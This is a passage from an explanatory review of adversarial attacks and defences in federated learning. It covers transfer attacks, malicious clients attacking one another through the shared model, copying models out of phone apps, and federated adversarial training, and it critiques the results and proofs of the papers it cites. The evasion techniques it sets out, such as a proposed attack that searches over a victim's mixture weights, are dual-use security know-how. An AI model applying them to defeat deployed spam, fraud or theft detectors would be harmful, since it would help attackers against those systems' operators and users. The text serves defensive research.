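Better methods reduced the number of clients needed. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and adding altered copies of the images to the training data, raised the rate with one client from about 3 to 36 per cent. The rate was 48 per cent with two clients and around 80 per cent with seven. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, gave a rate above 80 per cent with three clients. Part of the improvement came from the ImageNet photographs, which anyone can download, rather than from the clients' own data.

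A hostile client is more dangerous when the system has fewer, larger clients. With ten clients, as a group of hospitals might have, one hostile client achieved a transfer rate of more than 60 per cent, and two achieved 90 per cent.

Li and colleagues also trained surrogates on images from the same source that were not used in the federated training. These transferred less well, and a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, a related set with other classes, was ineffective. Training a surrogate on the target's outputs worked slightly better than the basic attack, but matching the data of one client took 500 queries. The surrogate trained federally on pooled data did better than the one built from queries at every size they tested.

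### Averaging, heterogeneity and transfer

Li and colleagues suggest that the federated model resists attack because its training data are spread over many clients and because the server averages the clients' models. To test both explanations, they varied one feature of the federated training at a time and attacked the resulting models using a centrally trained surrogate. They measured the relation between each feature and the transfer rate with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rate always rises with the feature, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

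| What increases | ResNet50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Most classes a client may hold (100 clients) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Evenness of the class mix | 0.59 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Inequality in the amount of data per client | −0.44 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Number of clients averaged per round | −0.79 | −0.83 |

The trends for the number of clients and for averaging are clear in both networks. Transfer falls when clients hold fewer classes, which makes the data more heterogeneous. The other two measures of heterogeneity had a visible effect only on ResNet50, where the effect of unequal amounts of data was borderline (p = 0.05). Combining more clients' models also lowered transfer when the server used methods other than averaging, including two meant to resist poisoning.

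All these tests used centrally trained surrogates, so a falling transfer rate may only mean that the target has become less like a centrally trained model. Li and colleagues advise defenders to average more clients in each round, and attackers to train their surrogates federally. An attacker who does this removes much of the difference between surrogate and target that the defender relies on, and the experiments do not show whether averaging still helps against such an attacker.

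Heterogeneous client data can produce a poor model even when the transfer rate is low. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially with ten clients. When the clients had similar data, clean accuracy was 66 per cent and robust accuracy under FGSM was 52 per cent. When each client had images of only one class, clean accuracy was 11 per cent and robust accuracy was 2 per cent. Random guessing among the ten classes would be about 10 per cent accurate, so the second model was barely better than chance even without an attack.

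Heterogeneity made no clear difference in a related system described in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024). Three to seven participants each train a separate network on their own share of the data. The networks are never merged; instead, the system averages their output probabilities for each image. With seven participants and transferred attacks, robust accuracy was 75 per cent when the shares differed in their mix of classes and 74 per cent when they did not. The mix differed only moderately, so this is weak evidence about extreme cases.

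The same study supports the suspicion about training settings. On CIFAR-10, robustness was about 35 percentage points higher when the participants tuned their own step size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) than in a conventional group of networks. The data split may have contributed too, since each participant had only a share of the data, while each network in the conventional group had learned from the whole dataset. On a second dataset, of clothing pictures, the tuning had no significant effect. Andreina and colleagues believe that different settings make the networks' gradients point in different directions, which hinders transfer. The central surrogates and federated targets that Li and colleagues compared differed in settings of this kind.

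### A lower bound that does not settle the question

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, based on a measure of transfer from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). Let $g'$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and $g$ the target's. An attacker who may change the input by a total distance $\varepsilon$ moves it along $g'$, because the surrogate's gradient is the only one available. For small changes, the target's loss then rises by about

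$$\Delta L = \varepsilon\,\frac{g'^{\top} g}{\lVert g' \rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert\, R, \qquad R = \frac{g'^{\top} g}{\lVert g' \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

With white-box access, the attacker would move along $g$ itself, and the loss would rise by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$. So $R$ is the fraction of this increase that the transferred attack achieves. It is at most 1, when the two gradients point the same way, and is 0 when they are at right angles.

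The theorem states that the expected value of $R$ is at least a certain quantity. The number of training steps $T$ is in its numerator. Its denominator grows with

$$\sum_{k} p_k^2 \sigma_k^2 + 6L\Gamma + 8(E-1)^2G^2 + \frac{4E^2G^2}{K}$$

In this sum, $E$ is the number of local steps per round, $K$ the number of clients averaged, $\Gamma$ the degree of heterogeneity, and $G$ an upper limit on the size of the gradients. The first term reflects random variation in the clients' batches, where $p_k$ is the weight of client $k$. To represent central training, Li and colleagues set $E = 1$ and $K = 1$, so the last two terms become $4G^2$. With several local steps these terms are larger, and the bound for a federated model is lower. They take this as support for the finding that attacks made with a centrally trained surrogate transfer less well to federated models.

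The conclusion does not follow, because a lower bound is only a value that the true quantity cannot fall below. If the bounds were 0.3 for central models and 0.2 for federated ones, the true values could still be 0.4 and 0.9. Showing that federated models suffer less transfer would require an upper bound for them that is below the lower bound for central models.

The bound also must fail once training has gone on long enough, because it grows without limit as $T$ increases, while $R$ can never exceed 1. The error is in a step of the proof that assumes the trained model's excess loss is at least the product of the lengths of two parameter vectors. Training drives the excess loss towards zero, but that product stays the same size.

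The claimed order also fails with one local step ($E = 1$). With ten clients, the last two terms then add up to $0.4G^2$, which is less than $4G^2$, so the federated model has the higher bound. Finally, the proof assumes a simple quadratic model with a single best solution, not a network like ResNet50.

A second theorem splits the expected error on adversarial examples into a fixed part and a part that shrinks as $1/n$ when the outputs of $n$ independently trained models are averaged. This result holds for a panel of separate networks, like the one Andreina and colleagues tested. FedAvg instead averages the parameters, which for a neural network is not the same as averaging the outputs, and its clients are not independent because they start every round from a shared model. The claim that federated models resist transferred attacks therefore rests on the experiments.

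### An anomaly detector for household electricity

All these tests used photographs, and none of the classifiers was used for security. Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025) compared central and federated training on a detection task in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*. Electricity companies look for unusual patterns in smart meter readings because they may reveal faulty equipment or theft. A thief who can alter the readings has a reason to make them look normal.

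The data came from 19 households in London, Ontario, with hourly readings over three years. Each household was a client. The detector took one day's 24 readings at a time and decided whether the day was anomalous. Nobody had labelled real anomalies, so Telila and colleagues treated every recorded day as normal and made artificial anomalies by altering recorded days. They either set one or two hours of the evening peak to zero or raised or lowered one or two readings by between 50 and 150 per cent. Lowering a reading by more than 100 per cent makes the consumption negative, which would be easy to spot in a home that generates no power.

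They trained an LSTM and a Transformer, two kinds of network for sequences, on clean data. Then they altered each day's data in the test set with FGSM or PGD, using full access to the model, or with random noise for comparison. In separate experiments, they attacked the training itself (poisoning).

| Detector | Training | Accuracy without attack | With random noise | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
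| LSTM | Central | 95.7% | 94.0% | 50.6% | 18.1% |
| LSTM | Federated | 91.6% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| Transformer | Central | 96.2% | 93.1% | 38.7% | 17.9% |
| Transformer | Federated | 86.7% | 86.1% | 34.1% | 27.1% |

Random noise did little harm, but the computed changes ruined the accuracy of all four detectors. The detectors choose between only two answers, so an accuracy of 18 per cent means PGD turned most of the correct answers into wrong ones. Federated detectors of a quite different kind therefore have the same basic weakness that earlier researchers found in image classifiers.

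Telila and colleagues conclude that federated models are more affected than central ones, and write that both attacks had a higher success rate against federated models. Their figures support this only for FGSM, which succeeded on 53 per cent of the days with the federated LSTM and 49 per cent with the central one, and on 71 per cent with the federated Transformer and 61 per cent with the central one. PGD succeeded more often against the central models, on 87 per cent of the days compared with 79 per cent for the LSTM, and 82 per cent compared with 76 per cent for the Transformer. The central models lost more accuracy in all four comparisons, partly because their accuracy was higher before the attacks.

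For catching theft, recall matters most, because it is the share of anomalous days that the detector flags. In every case, recall after the attack was lower for the federated model than for the central one. Under PGD, the central Transformer still flagged 52 per cent of the anomalies and the federated one 35 per cent. The central LSTM flagged 31 per cent and the federated one 24 per cent. At least one number in the federated LSTM's row must be wrong, though, because its F1 score, which should be an average of precision and recall, is higher than both. The federated detectors had also missed more anomalies before the attack.

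PGD had a larger perturbation budget than FGSM. FGSM moved each reading by 0.5 in the scale of the data. PGD took ten steps of 0.5 each without projecting the result back within a limit, so it could move a reading by up to 5. This difference may account for some of PGD's success. Both attacks also altered normal days, which a thief would have no reason to do, and were run as if the thief could change all 24 readings and had the detector's parameters.

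## One client attacks another through the model they share

In the electricity experiment, the researchers gave the thief the detector's parameters. A client in federated training gets the shared model's parameters from the server, so if it can read its computer's memory, it has the same classifier as every other client.

A malicious client can train honestly and then use its copy of the shared model to attack another client. For example, it can alter a spam email until its own copy of the filter lets the email through, then send it to another client, whose filter will let it through too. The failed attempts all happen on the attacker's computer, so limits on queries don't help.

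*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* concluded in 2019 that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion, because the server broadcasts the model. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) makes the same argument but leaves attacks on the finished model out of its survey. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* also counts former clients as a threat.

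### Hiding the model from the client

Li and colleagues doubt that clients have this access in practice, because apps such as Gboard protect the model. They consider breaking that protection harder than training a surrogate on a few clients' data.

Studies of ordinary phone apps suggest that such protection is often weak. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. Of these, 41 per cent did not encrypt their models. Encryption gave the others limited protection, because an app has to decrypt its model before running it. The researchers ran protected apps on their own phone and report a 66 per cent success rate in copying the decrypted models from memory. Some of the models recognised faces, checked that a live person was in front of the camera or detected malware. *Protecting On-Device AI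 Inference* (2026) describes a tool that extracted and reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

A model can be hard to attack even when the attacker has its file. Deng and Chen (2022) collected 245 models from real apps and found that existing attack programs could directly attack only 6.5 per cent of them. Their own approach, which included training substitute models, raised this to 47 per cent. One obstacle is that most models on phones can compute only answers, not gradients. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, describes tools that restore the ability to compute gradients. A federated client should need these tools less, because it already computes gradients when it trains.

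Huang and colleagues also point out that an attacker must get the altered input to the victim's model, which is difficult when the phone's owner decides what to photograph or record. This is a good objection to many attacks on phone apps, but it is weak for security uses because a spam filter reads messages from strangers and a thief trying to open a face lock chooses what the camera sees.

Special hardware offers stronger protection than encryption in software. Many phone processors have a trusted execution environment, an area whose contents the rest of the phone cannot read. It is usually too small for a whole network, so Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, proposed hiding only the first layers. If $a$ is the output of these layers, the gradient that an attacker needs is a product:

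$$\nabla_x L = \Big(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_a L$$

Their system, Pelta, hides the first factor. The client can still run the model, but it cannot complete the calculation that shows how to change the input.

In a simulation on CIFAR-10, Pelta raised a large image network's robust accuracy under PGD from 1 to 99 per cent. A smaller network, ResNet-56, went from 0 to 81 per cent, but reached only 57 per cent under a stronger version of PGD. The simulated attackers replaced the layers that Pelta hides with a random substitute. A better-equipped attacker could train a substitute, although Queyrut and colleagues argue that a client would lack the time and computing power. They also assume that the client knows nothing about the hidden parameters, which is doubtful if the network started as a public model. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on language models that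 recovers disguised parameters by comparing them with public ones. Pelta also does not protect against black-box attacks, including those that use examples transferred from a surrogate model.

Centrally trained models are exposed in the same way if their developer puts identical copies on every phone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, tried giving each device a slightly different version, with rearranged layers and altered parameters. Adversarial examples made on one device's version fooled other devices' versions 46 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an attacker who had the original model. The changes reduced accuracy by an average of about three percentage points.

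Federated learning makes that defence harder to use. FedAvg averages parameters position by position, so the clients in a round need networks with the same architecture. The developer could hand out different versions of the model after training, but a client that took part in the last rounds would already have a model close to the original.

Hiding the model is even harder when the clients are organisations that train it on their own computers. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, has tried federated fraud detection with partners including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. In the design Google Cloud describes, the server runs inside a trusted execution environment, but it starts by sending the participants a model. The first version was a test system with synthetic data.

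The objection is therefore strongest for a well-protected phone app, where reading the model takes skill and effort. But an attacker only has to read it on one phone, because every other client has the same model.

### Forty clients attacking one another

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) measured how much access to the shared model helps an attacker. It uses the term "internal evasion attack" for an attack by one client on another. An external attacker takes no part in the training and has to use a surrogate model.

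In the main experiment, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients, so each had a different mix of pictures. They trained a small image network in three ways. FedAvg gave all clients the same model. In local training, each client learned from its own data alone. The third method, FedEM, is a form of personalised federated learning, in which clients train together but each ends up with its own model.

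The attack was PGD with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 4.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each by about 0.08 in the units of the network's input.

Each client used its own model to make examples, then attacked every other client with them. The external attacker used a separate FedAvg model trained from a different random start.

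| Training | Internal attacker's access | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, internal attack | Robust accuracy, external attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | White-box | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Local | Black-box | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | Grey-box | 76% | 13% | 21% |

The FedAvg model was the most accurate, but it failed completely against attacks from other clients. The external attacker did only two percentage points worse than a client, so hiding the parameters from clients would have achieved very little for this undefended model. Li and colleagues similarly found that examples made on one federated model nearly always fooled another. The external attacker on the FedAvg model was well equipped, with a surrogate trained by the same method as the target, and an attacker with less suitable data would probably do worse.

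Local training seems to give the best protection partly because its models were inaccurate to begin with. An internal attack lowered their accuracy by only five points, but they misclassified 62 per cent of pictures without any attack, which left fewer correct answers for an attacker to change. An inaccurate model is also a poor surrogate for preparing attacks on another client's model. Li and colleagues found that attacks prepared with one client's data rarely transferred, and in local training every internal attacker has only its own data.

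The comparison is less certain because Kim and colleagues tested clean accuracy on the victim's own pictures and robust accuracy on altered versions of the attacker's pictures. A client that has seen few ships may misclassify another client's ships even if nobody has altered them. The tables do not give the victim's accuracy on the attacker's unaltered pictures, so some of FedEM's fall from 76 to 13 per cent may not be due to the attack. The problem is smaller for FedAvg, because its single model learned from every client's data. Li and colleagues' transfer rate avoids the problem by leaving out images misclassified before the attack.

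### Adversarial training and the attacker inside

Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with adversarial training. Clients replaced half of their training data with adversarial examples made with the same ten-step attack. The researchers' own defence, pFedDef, combines this method with FedEM.

| Adversarial training added to | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, internal attack | Robust accuracy, external attack |
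|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Local training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| FedEM (pFedDef) | 66% | 48% | 62% |

For FedAvg, robust accuracy against the external attacker rose from 2 to 77 per cent, three points below clean accuracy, but against other clients it reached only 30 per cent. An attacker's advantage from being a client grew from two points to 47.

The approximation from the previous section helps explain the difference. A white-box attack raises the target's loss by about $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$, where $g$ is the target's gradient, and a transferred attack achieves a fraction $R$ of that. Adversarial training generally makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input, which reduces $\lVert g \rVert$ and weakens both attacks. It also changes the directions in which the target remains weak, so an ordinary surrogate predicts them less accurately and $R$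 falls too.

Suppose adversarial training cuts $\lVert g \rVert$ from 10 to 4 and $R$ from 0.8 to 0.2. The white-box attack becomes 2.5 times weaker, from $10\varepsilon$ to $4\varepsilon$, while the transferred attack becomes ten times weaker, from $8\varepsilon$ to $0.8\varepsilon$. These numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. A client also receives the hardened model and can search it for the remaining weaknesses.

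The 77 per cent figure may be too favourable to the defence. Kim and colleagues describe an external attacker who trained a surrogate with ordinary FedAvg. An attacker who suspected that the target was hardened could also train the surrogate adversarially, which would probably make the two models more alike.

### Giving every client a different model

If the problem is that all clients have the same classifier, one remedy is to make their classifiers differ. FedEM was designed to improve accuracy when clients' data differ, but it also has this effect. It assumes that each client's data are a mixture from a few underlying sources, and trains one component model for each source. The experiments used three. Client $c$ combines them with its own weights:

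$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m}\, h_{\theta_m}(x)$$

Here $h_{\theta_m}$ is the $m$-th component and $\pi_{c,m}$ is the share of client $c$'s data that seems to come from source $m$. In each round, the client estimates which source each of its examples came from. It then updates its weights $\pi_{c,m}$ and trains each component, giving more influence to the examples that seem to come from that component's source. The server averages each component across clients and sends the results back, while each client keeps its own weights.

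Suppose the three components of a spam filter give a message spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A client with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets a combined probability of 0.77 and blocks the message. A client with the same weights in reverse order gets 0.35 and lets it through. The first client's filter may therefore block a message that got through the second client's filter in testing.

FedEM alone had a robust accuracy of only 13 per cent against attacks from other clients. Adding adversarial training raised this to 48 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for hardened FedAvg. Kim and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 60 per cent. FedEM with adversarial training also beat local training on all three measures, so weak models cannot explain the result. Protection varied between clients, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

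pFedDef classified 66 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, 14 points below hardened FedAvg and 27 points below ordinary FedAvg. It also did 15 points worse than hardened FedAvg against the external attacker. A developer who expected most attacks to come from outside, and could keep the model away from clients, would do better with hardened FedAvg.

Clients also do more work, since they train and exchange three components instead of one model and must generate adversarial examples. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends personalised adversarial training but notes that it takes more computation. Kim and colleagues reduce the load on weaker devices by having stronger ones generate more of the adversarial examples. If two clients have 1,000 similar examples each and the target is to make half of them adversarial, they need 1,000 adversarial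 examples altogether. If one client can make none, the other makes more than its 500, up to its own limit. With a limit of 70 per cent, it makes 700. The weights $\pi_{c,m}$ show which clients have similar enough data to stand in for each other. In the experiments, this sharing improved robustness most when few clients had computing power to spare, and left clean accuracy about the same. Robustness improved little once clients made more than 30 per cent of their data adversarial or used more than five PGD steps.

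### How different the models really are

Kim and colleagues attribute pFedDef's advantage partly to adversarial training pushing the clients' models further apart. Their main evidence is a measure called inter-boundary distance. Start from an input $x$ and move in a fixed direction $d$ until a model changes its answer, and call the distance travelled $N_d(h, x)$. For the models of two clients, $c$ and $c'$, the measure is

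$$I_d = \big\lvert N_d(h_c, x) - N_d(h_{c'}, x) \big\rvert$$

It is zero for FedAvg, because both clients have the same model. In the direction of an adversarial example, the average was 4.5 for FedEM and 32.7 for pFedDef. In the direction of an ordinary image from another class, it rose only from 6.8 for FedEM to 8.8 for pFedDef. The clients' models therefore seem to treat ordinary images similarly but respond differently to attacks.

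The larger figure has another possible explanation. Adversarial training aims to move the decision boundary further from each input. If one model changes its answer after a distance of 3 and another after 5, the difference is 2. If training triples both distances, the difference becomes 6, even though an attack in that direction still works on both. A second measure, which compares the directions of the models' gradients, hardly changed. It was 0.78 for FedEM and 0.85 for pFedDef, with a standard deviation between clients of about 0.5. Higher values mean less similar gradients.

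When Kim and colleagues made the clients' data more alike, FedEM became less robust to internal attacks, as expected if its protection came from differences between clients. But pFedDef became more robust, so adversarial training may provide more of pFedDef's protection than those differences do.

A simpler kind of personalisation also worked. After training a hardened FedAvg model, the clients continued training it separately on their own data. Their models became less alike, and robustness against internal attacks rose to about pFedDef's level. Clean accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted their small datasets, so the number of extra rounds matters. This method needs only one shared network and no assumptions about underlying sources.

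### Colluding clients and unknown weights

Several malicious clients can combine information from their different models. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to three attackers, each with data from a different one of the three sources. Each attacker computed a change to the same image, and the group applied the average of these changes. Larger groups succeeded more often against FedEM. Extra attackers made little difference against pFedDef, and Kim and colleagues conclude that pFedDef resists attackers who try various combinations of weights.

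The test leaves out a stronger attack. Every client receives all three components, so the only thing an attacker lacks is the victim's weights. These are three numbers that add up to one. In steps of 0.1, there are just 66 possible combinations. A single client could try all of them on its own computer and look for one change that works against most:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \frac{1}{66} \sum_{j=1}^{66} L\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_m^{(j)}\, h_{\theta_m}(x+\delta),\; y\Big)$$

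Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $S$ is the set of changes within the budget, and $\pi^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th guess at the weights. The same method worked against Magika with secret file positions, but here the attacker would not have to train any surrogates. Averaging changes that different clients computed separately is weaker, because the changes can partly cancel out, as Liu and colleagues found with the gradients of image models.

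Such an attack might still fail often, since all the components have had adversarial training. Giving the attacker the victim's exact weights would be a useful comparison. If robust accuracy stayed near 48 per cent, keeping the weights secret would matter little. If it fell to around 30 per cent, as for hardened FedAvg, the defence would depend on that secrecy, even though the weights are easy to guess.

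Colluding clients can also interfere with training. In a separate poisoning test, ten of the 40 clients scrambled the labels of their data, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary FedAvg and FedEM. Adversarial training limited the damage to both. FedEM may not work with the usual methods for screening out harmful updates, because the server combines several components instead of one model. Kim and colleagues warn that pFedDef could therefore be fragile if clients send very large random updates.

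### Results on faces and news articles

Kim and colleagues tested the defence on three other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model had to recognise combinations of four features, such as glasses and a hat. Fake News contains articles that the model had to classify as real or fake. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, internal attack | Robust accuracy, external attack |
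|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hardened FedAvg | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 78% | 35% | 61% |
| Fake News | Hardened FedAvg | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hardened FedAvg | 37% | 7% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | pFedDef | 35% | 16% | 29% |

On all three datasets, hardened FedAvg again resisted the external attacker better, and pFedDef resisted other clients better. The loss of clean accuracy was much smaller than on CIFAR-10, and on Fake News pFedDef was 18 points more accurate than hardened FedAvg. But clients who trained alone on Fake News also reached 79 per cent, so they gained no accuracy by joining. The task has only two possible answers, so a robust accuracy of 52 per cent is about what guessing would achieve.

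Fake News is the closest of these tasks to security, because somebody spreading false stories has a reason to evade the detector. A language model turned each article into a list of numbers, and PGD altered those numbers, not the article itself. An attacker would still have to write an article that produces the altered list, which is the inverse mapping problem that malware authors face. The CelebA model recognised features such as hats and did not control access to anything. Kim and colleagues use a spam filter to explain the danger of internal attacks, but they did not test a spam filter.

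## Federated adversarial training as a defence

The server in federated learning never sees the training data, so it can't make adversarial examples from it. Clients have to make the examples themselves during local training, as they did when Kim and colleagues tested pFedDef. Researchers call this federated adversarial training.

### One round of the min-max problem

The contest between attacker and developer that Mądry and colleagues described is a min-max problem:

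$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner part is the attacker's task of choosing a separate change $\delta_i$ for each example, and the outer part is the developer's task. Solving the inner part exactly is impractical for a large network, so training programs approximate it with PGD or FGSM.

Each $\delta_i$ concerns only one example, so the average splits neatly by client, as Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, write:

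$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \Big( \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in D_k} \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) \Big)$$

Here $D_k$ is the data of client $k$. The server sends out the global model and averages the results as in FedAvg, so only the local training changes. Before each gradient step, a client attacks its current copy of the model to make adversarial versions of some or all of the examples in the batch, then trains on these with their correct labels.

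If each client took one step per round on all its data, federated adversarial training would match central training, as in ordinary FedAvg. When clients take several steps, each prepares its adversarial examples against a model that has already drifted towards its own data. Zhu and colleagues found that the clients' models moved further apart as the attacks used in training became stronger.

### Why it is harder than central training

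Adversarial training with ten-step PGD computes ten gradients to attack each batch and one more to update the model, so it takes roughly eleven times as much work as ordinary training. FGSM attacks in one step, so it only doubles the work. *SAFE* (2026), a federated system for brain-computer interfaces, uses FGSM because its clients have limited computing power, but a model trained against one-step attacks may still fail against PGD.

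Adversarial training can also need many passes over the data, while a phone may take part in only a few rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* adds that a developer who can't inspect the data will find it harder to choose a sensible perturbation budget.

In *FedAPT*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem caused by heterogeneous data, which they call the class information gap. They imagine 100 classes divided among ten clients, so that each client has ten classes of its own. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs of classes then occur together on one client. For the other 91 per cent, no client has examples from both sides of the boundary that an attacker would try to cross.

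### The first test

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) were the first to test federated adversarial training, in *FAT*. They began with favourable conditions: 51 clients had equal shares of the data and all took part in every round. Half of each batch was adversarial. They then tried FE-MNIST, which contains handwritten characters from 3,500 users, with only three users training in each round. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under PGD.

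| Dataset | Central: clean / robust | Federated: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% / 92.8% | 99.1% / 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.3% / 80.4% | 88.7% / 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2% / 38.6% | 70.3% / 35.6% |
| FE-MNIST | 82.1% / 37.2% | 72.3% / 33.7% |

Without adversarial training, the federated FE-MNIST model had a robust accuracy of zero. Adversarial training at first failed to converge, whether half or all of each batch was adversarial. It converged when the researchers made 10 per cent of each batch adversarial for 200 rounds, then 80 per cent for the remaining 2,300. Switching to 50 per cent instead of 80 gave a robust accuracy of only 27.7 per cent, and switching after 400 rounds rather than 200 slowed training considerably.

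A developer would struggle to find such a schedule, because every attempt requires another long training run on the clients' devices. The FE-MNIST figures also overstate robustness. When Zizzo and colleagues attacked with 100 PGD steps from 40 random starting points, robust accuracy fell by a further 10 to 20 per cent for all the models, including the central one.

### Later remedies

Much of the later work tries to stop the clients' models from drifting apart. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (Shah, Dube and colleagues, 2021) reports large drops in both clean and robust accuracy, compared with central training, when communication was limited. It attributes the drops to the number of passes each client made over its data between rounds. The paper's method, FedDynAT, changes the schedule of local training, which reduced drift and improved both kinds of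 accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues instead changed how the server averages the clients' models, giving more weight to those with a low loss on adversarial examples, for instance 1.2 times the usual weight. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, this raised robust accuracy from 32.6 to 37.1 per cent under PGD and from 29.2 to 31.7 per cent under the stronger AutoAttack. Giving more weight to the clients with a high loss made the model worse. However, each client reports its own loss, so a malicious client could report a low one to gain influence.

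Another remedy addresses clients with different mixes of classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, add the logarithm of a class's local frequency to its score during training:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \operatorname{softmax}_{y}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}) + \log \pi_k\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the model's raw scores, and $\pi_k$ lists how common each class is on client $k$. If 90 per cent of a client's pictures show cats and 10 per cent show dogs, the adjustment subtracts 0.1 from the cat score and 2.3 from the dog score. The model must therefore learn to give dog pictures a higher raw dog score to classify them correctly. This makes each client's model less likely to favour the classes that are most common in its own data.

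On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy to 64.7 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for the best of six rival methods. The gain in robustness was smaller. Robust accuracy was 31.1 per cent under PGD, four points above the best rival, and 22.9 per cent under AutoAttack, less than half a point above. One of the rivals, FedRBN, spreads robustness from clients with the resources for adversarial training to those without. It reached 26.3 per cent under PGD.

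Recent methods suit weak devices better because they start from large pre-trained models and train only a small part of them. Zhai and colleagues freeze CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and train short sequences of numbers that accompany its inputs. Each client also receives a summary of the class names held by all the others, to narrow the gap in class information between clients. They report an 11.5 per cent improvement in robustness under 100-step PGD, but they trained with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

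In *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), clients share small additions to a pre-trained image network, and each keeps its own final layer, which assigns the labels. For the largest network tested, this design reduced memory use from 11.4 to 5.4 gigabytes and the time to upload an update from about 50 seconds to one second. On CIFAR-10 with a medium-sized network, Lorica's accuracy under PGD attack was 57.5 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for FedAvg with PGD training.

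The second figure should be treated with caution, because the same FedAvg model classified only 39.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst permitted change can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images. PGD must have missed successful attacks on that model, perhaps because the model had adapted to the patterns PGD produces.

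### How similar data help an attack to transfer

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, by Xiong and colleagues, considers clients whose models are similar but not identical. It uses FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$ to each client's loss to keep its model $w$ near the global model $w_t$. Each client uses the model it has trained locally, so an attacker has to prepare adversarial examples on its own model and rely on them to transfer to the victim's.

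Xiong and colleagues argue that an attack transfers better when the attacker's data resemble the victim's. They measure transfer by how much the loss on an adversarial example differs between the attacker's model and the victim's. If the difference is small, an example that greatly raises the attacker's loss must also greatly raise the victim's. They assume that this difference is at most $\iota$ times the distance between the two models' parameters, so they then need to bound that distance.

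Let $d_s$ be the distance after $s$ local steps of size $\eta$. Each step carries over the existing distance and adds some more because the clients have different data:

$$d_{s+1} \le b\,d_s + \eta\, G_s D, \qquad b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$$

$D$ measures the difference between the clients' class mixes. $G_s$ is the largest gradient that any class produces in the attacker's model, and $\gamma$ limits how fast gradients change with the parameters. Both clients start the round from the global model, so $d_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $m$ times gives

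$$\lvert L(w_A, x', y) - L(w_V, x', y) \rvert \;\le\; \iota\, d_m \;\le\; \iota\,\eta\, D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_{m-1-l}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_V$ are the attacker's and victim's parameters and $x'$ is the adversarial example.

The theorem in the paper has a plus sign between $\iota\eta D$ and the sum, but the derivation multiplies them. The correct bound is proportional to $D$ and is zero when the two clients have the same class mix, whereas the printed bound stays above zero.

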